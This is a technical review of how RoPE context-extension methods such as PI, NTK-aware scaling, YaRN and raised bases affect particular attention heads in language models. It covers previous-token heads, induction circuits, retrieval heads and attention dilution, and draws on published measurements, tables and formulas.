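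Sources sometimes disagree about which scaling method a model uses. Shang and colleagues write that Llama 3.1 uses YaRN to reach 128,000 tokens, while Li lists only a raised base for Llama 3. Li recommends storing all RoPE parameters with each saved model, including the original and target lengths, because a base, a PI factor and a YaRN factor are not interchangeable.

Some newer models have heads or dimensions that no scaling rule directly changes. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) notes that several leading models omit RoPE in selected layers, and rescaling has no direct effect on the heads there. GLM-5 and LongCat-Flash rotate only some of the dimensions in each head. In LongCat-Flash, 64 dimensions rotate and 128 do not. The unrotated dimensions add a term to the logit that depends on the content of the two tokens but not on the distance between them, so changing the base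 does not change that term for a given query and key.

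## Heads that attend by position

Position heads need the fast frequency pairs to tell one token from the next. PI slows these pairs as much as all the others, while YaRN does not change them. Content hardly affects where a position head attends, so the formulas give unusually definite predictions for this kind of head.

### How fast pairs pick out one distance

To attend to the previous token in any text, a head has to give every token nearly the same query and nearly the same key. Only distance can then change the logit. Barbero and colleagues proved that a RoPE head built this way can be as sharp as one likes. Take any nonzero vector $\psi$ and use it as every query and every key. Each pair's cosine is then highest at distance 0, which gives a diagonal head, in which every token attends to itself. To move the peak back by one token, rotate every key in advance by one step of RoPE:

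$$\ell(D) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_r |\psi^{(r)}|^2 \cos\big((D-1)\theta_r\big)$$

At $D = 1$ every cosine equals 1. At every other whole-number distance each cosine is below 1, because a nonzero whole number of steps at these speeds never adds up to an exact number of full turns. Scaling up $\psi$ widens the gaps between logits in proportion, so for any fixed maximum context length the weight on the previous token can be made as close to 1 as required.

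These heads rely mostly on the fast pairs to pick out a position. In a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, moving one token away from the peak reduces pair 0's contribution by 46 per cent and pair 63's by less than a hundred-millionth. One fast pair isn't enough, because after 44 tokens pair 0 is back within about one degree of where it started, so it contributes almost the same amount for the previous token as for the one 45 places back. Pair 1 is 23 degrees from its starting angle by then, which separates those two positions, and further pairs separate later positions that would otherwise score almost the same.

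Gemma 7B has learned something close to this construction. In its first layer, heads 5 (diagonal) and 8 (previous-token) stand out from the other 14 for their use of fast pairs. Barbero and colleagues compared these heads' logits on a short text with the maximum possible for the lengths of their queries and keys. For most tokens, head 5's logit for the token itself reached 70 to 81 per cent of that maximum. Head 8's logit for the previous token reached only 18 to 45 per cent, which they expected, since its weights must encode a different rotation for each pair. That logit still exceeded the one for the current token by 10.6 to 30. The smallest gap gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one. Diagonal heads in the last layers of Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also rely on fast pairs.

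A single head with no position encoding cannot attend by position. If the same token occurs twice in a row, the two copies have identical keys in the first layer, so neither can get more than half of the attention.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for such heads more widely. A head that always attends at the same distance, or offset, produces a diagonal line, or slash, on the grid of attention weights. They counted a head if its average weight at one offset was at least 0.1 over 500 long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct all have such heads at offsets below 5, and the slashes persist when random tokens replace the text.

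The slashes persist because the queries and keys hardly vary. Before rotation, a single direction accounted on average for over 90 per cent of the squared size of these heads' queries, keys or both. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the vectors of all tokens share a component, and the heads' weight matrices pick it out. In Qwen2.5, a large constant added to each query or key has the same effect.

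Cheng and colleagues also left some pairs unrotated, which is the extreme case of slowing them down. They split the 64 pairs of Qwen2.5 into fast, middle and slow thirds and stopped six pairs in one third at a time, with similar splits for the other models. Stopping fast pairs weakened the slashes in all three models, stopping middle pairs weakened them mildly, and stopping slow pairs had the least effect. This suggests that slowing only the slow pairs should leave these heads mostly intact, though the experiment did not test context extension.

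### Predicted effect of each scaling rule

Without retraining, PI with $s = 8$ stretches a previous-token head's profile so that it peaks at distance 8 instead of 1. The actual previous token now gets the logit that the original model would give at a distance of one eighth, so the head scores it almost as it used to score the current token.

The head also becomes less sharp, averaging over several tokens instead of selecting one. Near the peak, the logit falls roughly with the square of the distance from the peak, so stretching the profile by a factor of 8 makes the drop between neighbouring tokens about 64 times smaller.

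The table applies each rule to an idealized previous-token head with the same dimensions, base and window as the earlier worked examples. The head uses pairs 0 to 20 with equal strength. Before scaling, the previous token's logit is 10 above those of its neighbours, slightly less than the smallest gap measured in Gemma's head 8.

| Rule | Distance with most attention | Weight at that distance | Weight on the previous token |
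|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoPE | 1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| PI, $s = 8$ | 8 | 23% | 0.01% |
| NTK-aware, $s = 8$ | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| YaRN, $s = 8$ | 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Base 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Under PI, about 96 per cent of the attention falls on the tokens from 5 to 11 places back. NTK-aware scaling slows the rotation of most of the pairs this head uses, but over a single token the error is at most 4.4 degrees in any pair. YaRN does not change these pairs, and its temperature slightly sharpens the head's attention.

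These predictions come from the formulas and should hold best for heads whose queries and keys barely vary, including some in later layers. Scaling changes the vectors that later layers receive, but the heads Cheng and colleagues studied kept their attention patterns even on random text, so moderate changes in input may not matter much.

In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that scaling every head the same way makes previous-token heads drift towards tokens further back. Their argument covers common methods in general, with YaRN and a raised base as examples. The calculation supports their claim for PI, but for the other rules it predicts drift only in heads that depend on slower pairs than a typical previous-token head does.

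Some heads that attend by position probably rely on the middle rotary pairs, which YaRN slows by varying amounts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head model to report whether a marked token lay inside a window at a set distance. When the window was wider, the head learned to use pairs that rotate more slowly. A head that attends to the last few dozen tokens may therefore use the middle pairs.

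Heads tuned to a distant position are also more easily disrupted, because the alignment error grows with distance. At distance $D$, a pair that keeps a fraction $c_r$ of its speed is out by $(1-c_r)D\theta_r$ radians. Cheng and colleagues found faint slashes at offsets of 804, 937 and 1,934 tokens in Qwen2.5, with average weights of around 0.001. If a head in the worked example were tuned to 937 tokens, NTK-aware scaling would put even pair 1 out by about four full turns, so the peak should disappear. YaRN would leave pairs 0 to 20 aligned and put pair 26 out by more than one and a half turns. The peak might survive this, since Cheng and colleagues found that stopping middle pairs had little or no effect on the long-offset heads they tested.

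### Measurements before and after scaling

There is little direct evidence. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) chose one position head in Qwen2.5-0.5B by how strongly its attention depended on relative position, then applied YaRN with $s = 2$ and no retraining. The head's average attention profile stayed similar, as the formula predicts. The test covered only one head in a small model, with a mild scaling factor and the rule least likely to disturb that head. The average could also hide changes on particular inputs.

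No one appears to have published the same kind of measurement under PI, where the predicted change is largest, so the shift from distance 1 to distance 8 is still untested. Testing it would require only a previous-token head, a change to the rotation speeds and a plot of the attention weights.

Whole-model results are consistent with the prediction but don't confirm it. Gelberg and colleagues trained models of about half a billion parameters and, without training them on long text, tested them on inputs twice as long as their training length. In all three tests, the models had to retrieve facts planted in the input.

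| Rule | Several questions | One of several facts | All facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NTK-aware | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |

PI and NTK-aware scaling slow the slowest pair equally, and neither changes the temperature. The difference between them must therefore come from the faster pairs, which PI slows more. These include the pairs position heads use, but also many others, so damage to previous-token heads is only one possible cause. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) offers the more general explanation that PI disturbs the pairs' original periods and introduces unfamiliar angles.

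### Consequences for the induction circuit

Induction heads depend on previous-token heads. When A appears again after an earlier A and B, the circuit predicts B in two steps:

1. At B, an early head attends to the previous token and writes A's identity into B's vector.
2. At the second A, a later head looks for a token whose vector records that A came before it. It finds B, attends to it and copies it.

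The first step selects by position and needs fast-rotating pairs. The second step selects by content and has to work whether the earlier A is 20 tokens away or 2,000.

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer model by hand in which the first layer attends by position and the second by content. To match on the last $k$ tokens, the first layer uses $k$ heads with content weights set to zero, each reading from a different fixed distance between 1 and $k$. A single second-layer head compares the tokens they copied with the current context and gives each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with the number of matching positions. Trained transformers developed the predicted attention patterns. The construction uses a learned table of relative positions instead of RoPE, so it doesn't show how RoPE scaling affects this division of work.

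Hengyu Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, intervened on RoPE itself. For one pair, the effect of distance can be written as

$$\cos(\delta_r + D\theta_r) = \cos\delta_r \cos(D\theta_r) - \sin\delta_r \sin(D\theta_r)$$

The cosine term treats one step back and one step forward alike, while the sine term distinguishes them. Hengyu Li removed the sine term from one head at a time in three models and measured the loss on predicting repeated sequences. In each model, the most damaging removal was in one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores:

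| Model | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Hengyu Li's plot of the previous-token head's profile in Pythia-410m shows that the peak at the previous token flattened. Between 92 and 99 per cent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The weights also link the previous-token head to the three induction heads tested in Pythia-410m. For each induction head, the previous-token head's output matched what the induction head attends to better than the output of any other head in an earlier layer.

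This experiment did not rescale RoPE, but together with the stretched profile it suggests how PI would break the circuit. After PI with $s = 8$, the idealized early head writes a blend of the tokens 5 to 11 places before B into B's vector, instead of A's identity. A's identity is therefore spread over the tokens 5 to 11 places after A. If the later head still matched correctly, it would attend to those tokens and tend to copy the one 8 places after A. The usual test on repeated random sequences could check this, since the induction head's attention should move from one token after the earlier match to about eight.

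Other heads might not make up for the loss. Hengyu Li altered the remaining strong previous-token heads one at a time and saw almost no effect, possibly because several heads share the work, but PI changes all of them at once. Under NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, the first step of induction should still work, and any damage to induction is more likely to come from the second step.

Further training may repair the first step. Hengyu Li trained two-layer models from scratch while suppressing the sine term almost completely. The models still learned induction, though it took about 1.4 times as long, and their previous-token heads peaked at distance 1 through a different mechanism. This shows only that another solution exists, because a large pretrained model starts from weights that already rely on the original speeds.

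### Measuring a head's coupling to RoPE from its weights

If induction heads match on content, their logits should depend little on distance. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tested this without running text through the heads to measure their coupling. The measure, $\rho$, compares the part of a head's query-key matrix that changes with distance to the part that does not:

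$$\rho = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R_D - I) W_K \rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K \rVert^2}$$

Here $R_D$ applies the rotations for distance $D$ to all pairs, $I$ leaves them unrotated, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If $\rho$ is zero, none of these distances affects the head's logits. A high $\rho$ means the head could use position, though it may not on a given input.

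Bento compared $\rho$ with the heads' induction scores on repeated random sequences in four models:

| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of $\rho$ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

Strong induction heads thus couple weakly to RoPE, which supports the view that the second step of the circuit depends on content. But $\rho$ is less useful for finding induction heads, because many other heads also have low $\rho$. Bento did not report whether previous-token heads have high $\rho$, although the construction from fast pairs suggests they should.

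Bento then used $\rho$ to choose which heads to scale, applying YaRN with $s = 4$ only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest $\rho$. The other half, where the induction heads cluster, kept the original RoPE.

| Setting | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN on the high-$\rho$ half | 12.92 | 130.34 |

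Selective scaling did less damage than uniform scaling at both lengths. However, the trial did not include YaRN on a random half of the heads or on the low-$\rho$ half, so the gain may come simply from changing fewer heads. The perplexities at 4,096 tokens are also strangely high. Bento attributes them to testing near the context limit, but the unscaled model's perplexity was not unusually high at that length. YaRN without fine-tuning did far less harm in Ding and colleagues' test on mathematical papers, so this trial's settings or texts may account for much of the damage.

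The trial involved no retraining, and both test lengths lie inside Mistral-7B's native window, where the model needs no scaling and does best without it. It therefore measures how much YaRN harms performance on shorter inputs, but doesn't test whether the selective version extends the context. The ranking could reverse beyond the native window, because heads with low $\rho$ tend to put their weight on slow pairs, which reach unfamiliar angles there if left unscaled.

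## Heads that find content at a distance

For induction heads and retrieval heads to work, a content match must raise the logit by a similar amount at any distance. A fast frequency pair's contribution changes sign every few tokens as distance grows, so these heads rely on slow pairs. Scaling rules generally slow these pairs the most, except for PI, which slows all pairs equally.

### Why content matching uses slow pairs

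In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) demonstrated this in a small experiment. They trained an attention head to look up the value belonging to a query among randomly chosen keys and values. With RoPE, the queries and keys became small in the fastest-rotating dimensions. Removing those dimensions hardly affected the loss, while removing the slowest ones greatly increased it. Without RoPE, the head showed no such pattern.

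Large models also make heavy use of the slow pairs. Barbero and colleagues found that in every layer of Gemma 7B, queries and keys are longest, on average, in these pairs. Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, don't show this pattern. The heavily used pairs rotate at about 0.0003 radians per token or slower in Llama 3.1 8B, and at about 0.0006 or slower in Gemma, although the models have very different bases (500,000 and 10,000). About 37 per cent of Llama's pairs and 20 per cent of Gemma's are this slow, so a larger base seems to give heads more pairs that suit content matching.

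Barbero and colleagues conclude that slow pairs mainly carry meaning. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, object that a slow pair still changes with distance, but more gradually. They argue that training favours speeds that suit the distances between related tokens in the data. If related tokens are up to $W$ positions apart, the best speed is $\pi/W$, the fastest at which a pair makes no more than half a turn over that range. They tested this on artificial sequences in which a hidden value stayed constant for blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The trained models used an average speed of about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted $\pi$ divided by the block length. A head may therefore use slow pairs partly because the tokens it needs are far away, and those pairs may also carry rough information about distance.

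### How far a slow pair stays reliable

One head in Gemma 7B attends to a preceding apostrophe and otherwise defaults to the start-of-text marker. Barbero and colleagues traced this default to a single slow pair that turns about 0.0002 radians per token, or only a quarter of a turn over Gemma's window of about 8,000 tokens. Before rotation, the pair adds 24.9 to the query's dot product with the marker and subtracts 85.5 from its dot product with any other token.

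The vectors they published make it possible to estimate when this default would fail. At distance $D$, the pair's contributions are approximately

$$34\cos(D\theta - 43^\circ) \ \text{for the marker}, \qquad 141\cos(D\theta + 127^\circ) \ \text{for other tokens}$$

As $D\theta$ grows from 0 to 94 degrees over the window, the marker's contribution stays positive and the other tokens' contribution stays negative. At about 12,000 tokens the order reverses, and the pair contributes more to ordinary tokens near the start of the text than to the marker. Slowing the pair's rotation by a factor of 4 would delay the reversal to about 48,000 tokens. The estimate assumes that the queries and keys themselves don't change in longer text.

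This arrangement appears to be common. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that queries and keys in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B form tight clusters that tend to point away from each other, so most logits are negative. The attention sink has a very short key, so its logit is near zero and it receives the most attention by default. Beyond the trained length, rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap, and unrelated tokens can then outscore the sink. Wertheimer and colleagues think this is why unfamiliar angles do so much damage.

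For a head with only one frequency pair, Barbero and colleagues proved that such a failure is unavoidable in a long enough text. The argument has three steps:

1. To receive more than half of a head's attention, a token must have the highest logit.
2. As distance grows, the pair's angle comes arbitrarily close to every possible angle.
3. In a long enough text, one can therefore move the target to a distance where its logit is negative and, if necessary, move another token to a distance where its logit is positive. The target then gets at most half of the attention.

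The proof doesn't specify how long the text must be, and a head with several pairs might compensate. Barbero and colleagues consider the single-pair case informative because heads often concentrate on one slow pair. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) reach a more general result in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. As the context grows, the probability that a preference for one token over another reverses at a different position approaches 0.5. Their experiments suggest that multiple heads and layers do not solve the problem.

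Slowing a pair's rotation postpones the failure proportionally. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair in a 128-dimension head makes 2.4 turns over 128,000 tokens, but with a base of 500,000 it turns only 18 degrees. Barbero and colleagues believe this is why larger bases help with long contexts. They also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with the slowest quarter of the pairs left unrotated. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441, while a base of 500,000 gave 4.449. All these models used 8,000-token inputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether unrotated pairs help at greater lengths.

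A head can fail to match content even when its angles stay within the trained range. According to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), the extra attention a head gives to similar tokens over random ones shrinks with distance, so every context length requires a minimum base. With a base below that minimum, a model can keep a low perplexity but lose the ability to retrieve information. This qualifies Liu and colleagues' finding that lowering the base improved performance beyond the trained length. Although the slow pairs are the best suited to matching content in RoPE, *CoPE* (2026) attributes the weakening mainly to them and reduces it by softly clipping them.

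### Removing slow dimensions from retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama tested whether large models need these dimensions. They gave three instruction-tuned models a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Excluding attention to the start-of-text token, they selected heads that directed more than half of their attention from the question and answer to the documents. They then masked some of each selected head's 128 dimensions. The table shows accuracy averaged over trials with the answer in the first, tenth or last document.

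| Dimensions masked | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| 16 fastest | 55.0% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| 32 fastest | 53.4% | 56.9% | 56.5% |
| 16 slowest | 27.7% | 46.2% | 19.9% |
| 32 slowest | 15.2% | 36.6% | 0.6% |

In Llama, masking the 16 slowest dimensions reduced accuracy from 60 to 14 per cent when the answer was in the first document, but did not lower it when the answer was in the last, right before the question. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern, but milder. Over short distances, the faster dimensions may stay aligned well enough to match content. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell to about 20 per cent wherever the answer was.

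*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) added controls, using a task in which models had to recall a random five-character code from a sentence planted in a 4,096-token text. Bayram identified retrieval heads by how often a head's most attended token at the answer position lay in the planted sentence. In OLMo-2 7B, switching off all 87 retrieval heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

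Bayram then zeroed only the slowest dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads. Zeroing them in a single head had changed nothing, because the other heads could still supply the answer.

| Dimensions zeroed per head (of 128) | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

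Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions had no effect. Zeroing the 16 slowest in an equal number of non-retrieval heads from the same layers also had no effect, so the damage depended on which heads lost the dimensions. Perplexity on ordinary text barely rose, from 2.17 to 2.19. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same treatment of 30 heads reduced recall to 0.31, but the effect was less specific. Perplexity rose by about 10 per cent, and when Bayram treated non-retrieval heads instead, recall fell to 0.92. At 8,192 tokens, Qwen2.5's recall was 0.22, compared with 0.28 at 4,096 in the matching run.

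The result also depends on how many of the retrieval heads are treated. With 30 per cent of Qwen2.5 14B's retrieval heads treated, zeroing slow dimensions reduced recall by 0.045 more than zeroing fast ones. The difference grew to 0.585 with half of the heads treated and 0.975 with all of them. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.005 with 31 per cent treated and 0.69 with all of them. A test on a fixed 30 heads can therefore miss a large effect. The next table compares five models with half of the detected heads treated and an eighth of each head's dimensions zeroed.

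| Model | Extra recall lost by zeroing slow rather than fast dimensions | Recall with slow dimensions zeroed in non-retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.585 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The control failed for Mistral because treating its supposed non-retrieval heads eliminated recall. When Bayram selected heads with a stricter copying test, treating Mistral's retrieval heads eliminated recall and treating the others had no effect. This suggests the original test had missed important heads. The evidence that retrieval needs slow dimensions is strong for OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 7B, where Bayram repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The other results come from single runs, and all of them use 8-bit weights and one simple task.

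None of these experiments slowed a pair. Zeroing a pair's dimensions removes its term from the logit, while slowing it changes only the angle:

$$\text{zeroed: } 0, \qquad \text{slowed: } |q||k|\cos(\delta + c\,D\theta)$$

A slowed pair can still contribute its full strength to a match, and its contribution varies less with distance. In OLMo-2, which has a base of 500,000, the 16 slowest dimensions form eight pairs, which rotate by at most 2.4 degrees over 4,096 tokens. Slowing them eightfold would change their angles by about 2 degrees at most and should hardly affect this test. Such small angles carry little information about position, so the experiment more likely removed content that the heads needed for matching. Bayram argues instead that these dimensions encode long-range position, which would help explain why a larger base improves recall.

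Bayram also tested the idea that a large base prevents retrieval heads from forming, by counting them in four models:

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

Models with larger bases did not have fewer retrieval heads. But OLMo-2 has nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1 at the same base, so other differences between models matter. The comparison is between separately trained models, so it doesn't show how raising a model's base changes its heads.

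### Which pairs dominate before and after extension

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension*, compared original and extended models. They first recorded which five pairs contributed most to the logit for randomly chosen queries and keys in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and versions of both extended to 64,000 tokens with YaRN. Slow pairs dominated in most heads, and extension did not noticeably change the distribution of contributions across pairs.

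They then examined how the dominant pair varied with distance. If $g_r$ is pair $r$'s contribution to the dot product for a query and key, the dominant pair is a weighted average of the pair numbers:

$$\text{dominant pair} = \sum_r r\,\frac{e^{g_r}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

A higher number means that slower pairs contribute more. Hong and colleagues calculated this number for each token's 100 most attended tokens in 17 prompts and averaged the results at each distance. The dominant pair shifted steadily with distance in some heads of Llama 2 7B but showed no clear relationship with distance in others.

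The dominant pair changed abruptly past 4,096 tokens, Llama 2's trained length. Baichuan 7B, another model with a 4,000-token window, behaved similarly. Three extension methods removed the break and continued the trend from the original window over the longer range. They were YaRN; CLEX, which learns a continuous rule for adjusting the rotation speeds; and Self-Extend, which keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and assigns distant ones to groups that share a position.

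Hong and colleagues did not analyse how fine-tuning affects these heads. Self-Extend requires no fine-tuning, however, so changing the positions alone can apparently remove the break. In a separate test, Hong and colleagues removed the rotation matrix from the original model's calculation. The break disappeared, while the pattern below 4,096 tokens hardly changed. The break therefore comes from the rotation, but the steady trend inside the window may come largely from the content of the queries and keys.

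Hong and colleagues tested whether these distance-correlated heads matter. They ranked heads by the correlation between distance and dominant pair, switched off the top 5 or 10 per cent, and compared the results with switching off random heads. The table shows question-answering scores on inputs longer than 8,000 tokens.

| Task | Self-Extend: all heads | 5% random removed | 5% top removed | CLEX: all heads | 5% random removed | 5% top removed |
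|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 21.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 12.0 |
| MultifieldQA | 27.3 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 34.7 |
| HotpotQA | 40.2 | 37.0 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 22.2 | 27.2 |
| 2WikiMQA | 28.1 | 22.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

Under Self-Extend, the top heads were crucial for HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA. On HotpotQA inputs below 4,000 tokens, removing them did no more harm than removing random heads, which suggests that their role is specific to long inputs. Under CLEX, Qasper was the only task where removing them did more harm than removing random heads, and on two tasks the model scored higher without them than it did intact.

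With YaRN, removing the top heads clearly reduced scores on question answering and code completion. It also made retrieving a passkey (a code hidden in long text) less accurate, by about the same amount at every length. Hong and colleagues interpret the passkey result as sensitivity to distance, but removing heads with a general role in retrieval would produce the same result. They did not check how many of the top heads were also retrieval heads.

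Hong and colleagues call these heads "Positional Heads". In their study, the heads shift between pairs as distance grows and help answer questions about long documents. Barbero and colleagues use almost the same name for position heads, which depend on fast pairs and ignore content. Hong and colleagues' finding that extension continues the pattern of "Positional Heads" therefore doesn't show that a previous-token head survives extension.

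### Longer range and coarser resolution

This evidence could mean that scaling extends a content head's existing pattern, so the head does the same job over a longer range. It could also mean that the pattern survives but the head becomes worse at telling positions or tokens apart. For a head that uses only pairs slowed by a factor of $s$, the stretched distance profile supports parts of both interpretations. A token that outscored another throughout the original window still does so throughout the extended one, but moving a token by one position changes the logit only about $1/s$ as much, so the head locates tokens less precisely. Hong and colleagues' plots could not reveal this loss of precision because they show which pairs dominate, not how much the logit changes from one position to the next.

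Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie observed the stretching directly in a two-layer model. They trained it on eight pairs of items, with the answer always in the middle of the sequence and at a fixed distance from the question. On sequences twice as long, the unmodified model still attended at the old distance, while PI with $s = 2$ moved its attention towards the new middle. Stretching helps when the relevant distances grow with the input and hurts when they don't. Relevant distances may partly grow this way in ordinary language, since the researchers found that the statistical dependence between tokens had a similar shape under coarser and finer tokenization. This evidence is indirect because changing the tokenizer doesn't change the length of the document.

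Theoretical work describes the same exchange. Du and colleagues proved that raising the base helps a model distinguish tokens at the expense of positions, and that no base preserves both indefinitely. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, defined measures of both failures that apply to individual heads:

- Semantic reversal: the share of distances at which a query prefers the wrong one of two keys, given that it preferred the right one at distance zero.
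- Positional insensitivity: a change in logit between adjacent positions that is too small, relative to the size of the pairs' contributions, to tell them apart.

In tests across 49 long-context task settings, retrieval tasks were relatively more prone to positional insensitivity and reasoning tasks to semantic reversal. The rankings for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were similar overall (correlation 0.66) but differed sharply on tasks that required finding the item next to a target.

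The researchers strengthened, weakened or froze the fast pairs in selected heads according to each task's profile, which raised accuracy in nearly two thirds of the settings. The largest gains were 20 percentage points for Qwen3 and 25 for Llama. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of several adjustments for each setting. They also didn't compare the same heads before and after extension. Still, the results suggest that retrieval can suffer from poor positional precision even when a head has enough range.

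Arithmetic is a clearer example of lost precision. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie gave Llama 2 7B long lists of unrelated arithmetic problems. Adding problems lengthens the input without moving the digits within each problem further apart. With PI, the model could answer some problems beyond its original 4,096-token window, where it had previously failed, but it was less accurate within that window. At 16,000 tokens, its perplexity on answer tokens was about 16, worse than the 10 expected from guessing digits at random. Damage to position heads may account for some of this loss. YaRN should preserve more local precision, but this experiment did not test it.

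## How widely heads spread their attention in longer inputs

A head's softmax attention weights sum to 1, so every token added to the input takes some attention from the others, even if its logit is low. In a long input, a head can therefore lose most of its effect even when it ranks every token correctly. Researchers call this attention dilution. It would happen without RoPE, and changing RoPE's rotation speeds does not prevent it.

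### How additional tokens dilute attention

Suppose one token matches the query, and its logit exceeds that of every other token by $g$. Among $N$ tokens, its attention weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + N - 1}$$

With a lead of 8, $e^g$ is about 2,981. The matching token gets 42 per cent of the attention among 4,096 tokens, but only 2.2 per cent among 131,072. It still has 2,981 times the weight of any other token, so the head's retrieval score would not change, but at the longer length nearly 98 per cent of the weight in the head's output goes to other tokens. To keep half of the attention, the matching token needs a lead of $\ln(N-1)$, which is 8.3 at the shorter length and 11.8 at the longer one.

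In real text, the other tokens don't all have the same logit, and a few that resemble the relevant token can matter more than thousands of irrelevant ones. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) tested this with a sentence that gave a secret four-digit code for a noun such as "river". The surrounding text was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or competing statements in the same format. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens was at least 96 per cent with neutral text and between 11 and 21 per cent with competing statements. Statements that gave a different code for the same noun reduced accuracy the most.

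In each of five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, Yinuo Liu also chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short input, and measured how much attention they still gave it in longer ones. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, this share explained 35 to 58 per cent of the variance in how much the right answer's probability fell, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2 to 8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability barely fell until the share had dropped to about 35 per cent, then fell steeply.

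Dilution by neutral text therefore seems mild in these models, at least within their context windows. Their retrieval heads may have leads well above 8, or later layers may still be able to use a weakened signal. A rival statement with the same logit as the evidence gets the same amount of attention at any length, so the evidence can never get more than half. The experiment used one simple task and did not intervene on attention, so although attention on the evidence predicted the loss, it may not have caused it.

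### What YaRN's temperature restores

YaRN counteracts dilution by multiplying every logit by a constant that grows with the scaling factor. Extending the context window from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens gives $s = 32$ and a multiplier of 1.81, which increases a logit lead from 8 to 14.5. The table shows the effect on tokens with different leads.

| Lead before sharpening | Weight among 4,096 tokens | Among 131,072, no sharpening | Among 131,072, YaRN |
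|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18% | 0.006% | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 1.8% | 0.06% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 42% | 2.2% | 94% |
| 12 | 98% | 55% | over 99.99% |

The multiplier restores the original weight at only one lead. Keeping a token's weight constant requires adding about $\ln s$ to its lead, so the multiplier has to be $1 + \ln s / g$. YaRN's is $(1 + 0.1\ln s)^2$, and the two are equal when

$$g = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.01\ln s}$$

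For $s = 32$, this gives a lead of about 4.3. Tokens with smaller leads end up with less than their original weight, and those with larger leads end up with more. A token with a lead of 8 needs a multiplier of only 1.43 to recover its original weight. With fixed scaling, the sharpening also applies to short inputs, where it would raise the 42 per cent in the table to 99.8 per cent.

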